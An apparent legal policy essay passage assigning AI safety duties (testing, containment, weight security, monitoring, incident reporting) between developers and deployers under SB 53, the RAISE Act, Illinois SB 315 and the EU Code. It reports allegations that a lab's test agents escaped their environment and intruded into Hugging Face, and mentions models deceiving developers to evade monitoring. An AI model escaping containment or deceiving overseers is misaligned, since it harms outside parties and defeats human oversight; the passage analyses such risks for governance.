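| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Required | 15 days | The plan must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but no audit is compulsory |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Required | 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Required from January 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audit from January 2028 |
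| EU Code of Practice | A plan is required, and sometimes a published summary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators normally required |

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover testing, security, incidents and the developer's internal use of its models, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer chooses its own thresholds and precautions, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow them.

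The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The statute would therefore not help the pharmacy patient.

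Neither California's law nor Illinois's forbids a developer from passing the cost of a violation to its customers. California's SB 53 bans contracts that stop safety staff from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't ban contracts that make customers reimburse the developer for a penalty. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability under the bill to customers in return for access to its products. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

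A developer cannot hand over its duties under SB 53. It can pay someone else to write its safety plan, but the attorney general would sue the developer if the plan were missing. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer that files every document can still be liable for careless testing. The exception is a contract with a federal agency, which overrides SB 53 where the two strictly conflict.

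These duties are owed to the public, and only California's attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53. Both SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but neither legislature turned that statement into a right for injured people to sue.

The published plans could still help victims in ordinary negligence cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that even voluntary safety standards carry weight in American courts, because judges ask what a reasonable company would have done. The paper cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A developer that skips a cheap test could not defend itself by pointing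 out that its competitors skip it too.

### Hiring an outside auditor

Audits are the clearest example of work that a developer can delegate while remaining responsible for it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to check its compliance. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

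The Act does not make a clean audit a defence, so a developer remains responsible for breaking a promise in its safety plan even if the auditor misses the breach. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from relying on developers' own reports. New York's legislators considered a similar requirement but removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

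An audit of this kind checks whether the developer followed the law and its plan, not whether the model is safe. Hiring outsiders to test the model itself raises a harder problem, because their mistakes can injure people. Suppose a developer pays a testing firm $400,000 to find out whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The firm carelessly skips a third of the tests, and attackers later use the model to cause $30 million of harm that the skipped tests would have prevented.

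A developer that chose and supervised the testing firm with care might owe nothing for the firm's mistake under the ordinary rule, but it would owe the victims $30 million under a non-delegable duty. If the contract limited the firm's liability to its $400,000 fee, the developer could recover only that amount and would bear the other $29.6 million, so it would have a strong reason to read the test results closely.

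### Testing and training before release

**Testing for dangerous capabilities** should stay with the developer on all four tests. Nobody else can examine a model before release without the developer's permission, and customers cannot tell whether the developer's testing was careful or token. A missed danger reaches every product built on the model. The victims of a chemical attack cannot protect themselves, and the attackers are unlikely to compensate them. Outside evaluators and government agencies can do much of the testing, as long as the developer remains accountable for it.

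Supporters of deployer responsibility could accept this duty but argue that the attacker's crime should end the developer's liability. That would defeat the duty's purpose, since the tests exist to prevent such crimes. Supporters of fixed duties might want strict liability, which would hold a developer liable even if it tested carefully and missed the danger. The economic case for strict liability is strongest for rare disasters, but a developer could not pay for the worst of them whether or not liability is strict.

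An open-weight developer cannot correct downloaded copies, so it should also run trial fine-tunings before release, including attempts to remove safeguards.

**Training the model to behave safely** should also stay with the developer for behaviour that almost every product needs, such as refusing to help with weapons. A deployer can test the model's answers, but it cannot inspect or repeat the original training. The duty is to take reasonable care, since no developer can guarantee that a model will never give a harmful answer.

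Whether a model's behaviour is safe sometimes depends on the customer. A computer security company may need detailed discussion of hacking that would be dangerous in a homework app. If the company asks the developer to relax a safeguard, the developer should be responsible for checking who the company is, and the company for how it uses the model. Supporters of sharing duties would extend this approach to many more settings. It works well as long as the customer knows which safeguards it has given up.

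An open-weight developer should be responsible for the model it released and for weaknesses that ordinary fine-tuning predictably creates. Someone who deliberately removes the safeguards should be responsible for doing so. Supporters of fixed duties may reply that the developer knew somebody would remove them, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would probably leave the developer liable for that reason. This argument is persuasive for a model that could help cause mass deaths, because the developer could have decided not to publish it. Publishing is much easier to defend for a model that can only write spam.

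### Containing models: California's suit against OpenAI

A developer's duty to contain models during internal tests begins before there is any deployer. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face's systems in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without the safeguards it puts on its public products, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its AI agents had left the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

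The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says the company then obstructed his investigation by withholding details.

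OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). OpenAI also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It says it has cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

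The point about other laboratories would be a weak defence to a negligence claim, as the tugboat case illustrates. It may help OpenAI show that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably, but a court could then ask whether a careful company would have run the tests at all.

California is relying on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which is a harm to rights the whole community shares. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. Even 1,000 violations by each would cost only $5 million in total, so the orders could matter far more than the penalties.

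The case also reveals a gap in SB 53. The law treats losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. An intrusion that injured nobody might therefore not be reportable, even if it was a serious warning.

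Containment is the clearest case of a duty that should stay with the developer. Hugging Face had no way to inspect OpenAI's test environment, and the complaint argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. Kierans and colleagues stress that AI risks arise during development as well as after release. Supporters of deployer responsibility cannot assign this duty to a deployer, because there is none during testing. They could still object to strict liability for research, which applies without fault, but that objection does not rule out a duty of care.

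If a developer pays a contractor to build or run the test environment, the developer should still be liable to outsiders for the contractor's mistakes, much as Ramona Rath was for her mechanic's. It could then claim the money back from the contractor. This duty stays the same even if the developer plans to publish the model's weights later, because the tests come before release.

### Securing the parameters

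**Securing model weights** (the model's learned parameters) should also stay with the developer. Customers who use an API never hold the weights and cannot verify how well the developer guards them. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and run it without any monitoring by the developer.

Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear law, which holds an operator liable for harm caused by third parties if the operator's security was inadequate. They infer that AI companies should be responsible for harm from their systems even when others misuse them. But the precedent supports liability for a theft that proper security would have prevented, not for every crime that a paying customer commits.

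A cloud company that hosts the model has its own copy and should be responsible for guarding it. The victim should be able to sue the developer as well, even if the host alone was careless. The developer chose the host, which would be doing part of the developer's job, and neither the public nor most customers could check the arrangement. Supporters of sharing might prefer to leave the developer out in such cases.

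For an open-weight model, the duty to secure the weights lasts until publication. The EU Code of Practice likewise requires security measures until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them. After publication there is nothing left to keep secret, so safety has to depend more on the decision to publish.

### Retesting fine-tuned models

**Screening and retesting fine-tuned models** on the developer's servers should be a shared duty, because the developer is better placed to run a general safety test and the deployer a specialist one. The case for making the developer solely responsible is weaker when a problem affects only one deployer's customers. But if that deployer is a small software firm, its customers may be able to collect compensation only from the developer.

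The developer should therefore have a non-delegable duty to screen the training data and run the general test before switching the model on. It could pay a testing company to do this, or even ask the customer, but it would still be liable if either did the work carelessly. The deployer should be responsible for the specialist test, such as the pharmacy software firm's check of answers about warfarin.

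When a cloud company runs the fine-tuning, it should be responsible for the general test, because it holds the new version. The developer should supply suitable test questions and warn the company about known problems. With open weights, whoever fine-tunes the model should do both tests.

The statutes barely cover this work. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, but the developer describes in its own plan how it decides whether a change is substantial. It could easily decide that a customer's routine fine-tuning never counts as a substantial change.

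Supporters of fixed duties might make the developer responsible for the specialist test as well, since it profits from every model it fine-tunes. That would protect patients better when the deployer is poor, but the developer would need experts in each customer's field. Supporters of deployer responsibility would say the customer should do all the testing because it chose the data, but customers often cannot predict what harmless-looking data will do to a model.

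### Monitoring, warnings and incident reports

**Monitoring for severe misuse**, such as attempts to build weapons or launch large cyberattacks, should normally stay with an API developer. Suppose a criminal group spreads an attack over 30 products built on the same model. Each deployer would see only a few odd requests, but the developer could notice the same malicious code in all 30. The victims of such misuse are usually strangers with no chance to protect themselves.

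Privacy is the main reason for an exception. If a hospital does not let the developer read its staff's conversations, the developer should make sure that the hospital or the host can monitor them and will report serious misuse. The developer would then be responsible for making that arrangement carefully, but not for every alert the hospital missed. Similarly, a school can arrange transport without being legally responsible for how the taxi is driven.

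Supporters of fixed duties may call this a loophole, because a developer could sell privacy to avoid responsibility. A law could close much of it by allowing the exception only when the customer has staff able to do the monitoring. Supporters of deployer responsibility worry instead that developers will read everything to protect themselves. Limiting the duty to severe misuse gives developers less reason to do so. Only the company running a copy of an open-weight model can monitor it, and nobody can monitor a copy on a criminal's own computer.

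**Warning deployers about known hazards** should stay with the developer, because deployers can't ask about a weakness they have never heard of, and the same warning may be useful to thousands of companies. A reseller or host can deliver the warning, but the developer should check that it arrives. An open-weight developer can publish warnings alongside the model and contact the users it knows about, though many people will never see the warnings.

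The three views largely agree on this duty, since even the case for deployer responsibility depends on good warnings. Supporters of that view would add that a clear warning should end the developer's responsibility. It should if the deployer can act on the warning, for instance by turning on a filter, but not if the developer could cheaply repair the fault.

**Reporting incidents** has to be shared, because the company that learns of an injury is often not the one that can explain it. Under the Illinois Act, the developer's 72-hour reporting period begins when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that a serious incident has happened. Suppose a hospital discovers on 1 March that an AI agent has escaped control and injured patients, but does not tell the developer until 20 March. The developer could meet its deadline by reporting on 22 March, three weeks after the hospital found out.

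A law could prevent such delays by requiring deployers to report serious failures promptly to the developer or the regulator. Each company should answer for what it knew and failed to report. Holding the developer also responsible for the hospital's failure to report, as supporters of fixed duties might, is reasonable only if the developer never gave its customers a way to report problems.

Reports from outsiders are especially important for open-weight models, whose developers may never hear about an accident. California's SB 53 lets the public report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Neither SB 53 nor Illinois's law would require a report of the pharmacy patient's bleeding, because one person's injury from a wrong answer does not meet their definitions of a reportable incident. Reports of such everyday injuries would have to come under medical or consumer law.

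### Correcting faults and making truthful claims

**Correcting or withdrawing a faulty model** is also a shared duty. With an API, only the developer can repair the model, and one repair fixes it for every customer. But a pharmacy chain can stop using its assistant within minutes. Each should be responsible for the part it controls. If the developer has told the chain about a serious fault and the chain keeps the assistant running, most of the responsibility should move to the chain.

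Supporters of deployer responsibility might object that suddenly withdrawing a model can do harm, for example if a hospital relies on it to sort urgent cases. In such cases, the developer should give notice or keep a restricted version running where that is safe. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 expressly requires a developer to withdraw a faulty model, although the developer must explain in its plan how it responds to critical safety incidents.

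An open-weight developer can publish a repaired version and a warning but cannot make anyone install it. The developer accepted that limit when it released the model, so it should still be responsible for faults that careful testing would have found. Once it has published the repair, companies still running the old version should be responsible for not replacing it.

**Truthful safety claims** are the responsibility of whoever makes them. Customers cannot check a developer's description of its tests against the tests themselves, and a misleading claim can influence every deployer at once. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer should answer for its claims even if a public relations firm writes them, and whether or not the model's weights are open.

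A deployer should likewise answer for its own advertising. If the software firm tells pharmacies that its assistant "never misses an interaction", it cannot blame the laboratory for that promise. But if the firm honestly repeats a false test result from the laboratory, the patient should be able to sue the laboratory for the original statement. Few people on any side would defend passing on the duty to answer for one's own statements, though some might limit lawsuits by people who never read the statement.

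### What should pass to deployers

By contrast, the four tests support making the deployer responsible for **fitness for a particular use**. The deployer chose the use and can test for it, while the developer may not know that the product exists. A bad fit usually affects only that product's customers. The deployer should remain responsible even if it pays a specialist to check the fit.

When a developer promotes its model for a particular use, it should share the deployer's duty to test the model for that use, because it has chosen the use too. A developer that advertises a model for checking prescriptions, for example, should be responsible for testing it on that task. Writing "not for medical use" in its terms should not protect the developer if its sales staff are offering the model to hospitals.

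Supporters of fixed duties can fairly object that the pharmacy patient may be unable to collect from a software firm with only $200,000. Requiring the firm to carry insurance is better than moving the duty to the developer, because the developer still could not do the specialist work well. If the firm cannot buy insurance, the next best option might be to make the developer cover the shortfall, at least where it can choose its customers.

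**Human supervision** should pass to the business that uses the product. The pharmacy chain hires the staff, sets their workload and decides whether to keep a second check, so the chain should usually be responsible for supervision rather than an individual pharmacist. Supporters of deployer responsibility might put more of the burden on the pharmacist as a licensed professional. That is fair when the pharmacist ignores an obvious warning, but not when the chain has allowed only ten seconds to check each answer.

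The developer still has to make supervision possible, and it should be responsible for this as it is for safe training. A deployer cannot properly oversee an agent that hides its actions or cannot be stopped halfway through a task. The duty along the chain from developer to deployer to user stays the same when a model is open-weight, though the company running the copy may also have to add its own logs and stop controls.

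**Notices to users** should come from the deployer, which knows who its users are and what they are likely to misunderstand. The pharmacy chain should tell pharmacists that the assistant can miss interactions, and tell patients when they are typing questions into an AI system. The developer should supply accurate facts for those notices. Supporters of fixed duties may object that people ignore notices, and they are right that a notice should not replace a cheap repair. The same division applies to open weights, though the deployer may have to find out more about the model by itself.

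**Sector rules** should stay with the businesses they already cover. A pharmacy must follow pharmacy law whatever software it buys, and an employer must not discriminate even if a tool recommends it. These rules often require a licence that the developer does not have. A developer that sells a regulated product, such as a medical device, should meet the same rules as any other seller. Supporters of sharing would also require the developer to give deployers the documents they need to comply, which is reasonable because nobody else has those documents.

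### The allocation in full

| Duty | Allocation | Who may do the work | Who should answer for it | With open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Stays | Developer or outside evaluators | Developer | Same, with tests of likely fine-tuning |
| Training for safe behaviour | Stays | Developer | Developer, for safeguards most products need | Developer answers for the version it released |
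| Containing models in internal tests | Stays | Developer or contractor | Developer | No change |
| Securing model weights | Stays | Developer and host | Developer, and the host for its own copy | Ends on publication |
| Screening and retesting fine-tuned models | Shared | General test: developer. Specialist test: deployer | Each for its own test | Whoever fine-tunes the model |
| Monitoring for severe misuse | Stays, with a privacy exception | Developer, or a deployer or host with access | Developer, unless it has properly arranged for someone else to monitor | Whoever runs the copy |
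| Warning of known hazards | Stays | Developer, directly or through a host | Developer | Developer, by public notice |
| Reporting incidents | Shared | Developer and deployer | Each for what it knows | Mostly deployers and hosts |
| Correcting or withdrawing a model | Shared | Developer repairs the model, deployer stops the product | Each for its own part | Developer publishes a repair, others install it |
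| Truthful safety claims | Stays | Developer's staff or hired writers | Developer, for its own claims | No change |
| Fitness for a particular use | Passes on | Deployer or a specialist | Deployer, and the developer if it promotes that use | No change |
| Human supervision | Passes on | Deployer's staff | Deployer | Deployer may need to add controls |
| Notices to users | Passes on | Deployer | Deployer | No change |
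| Sector rules | Passes on | The regulated business | The regulated business | No change |

A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is also the deployer, so all fourteen duties fall on it.
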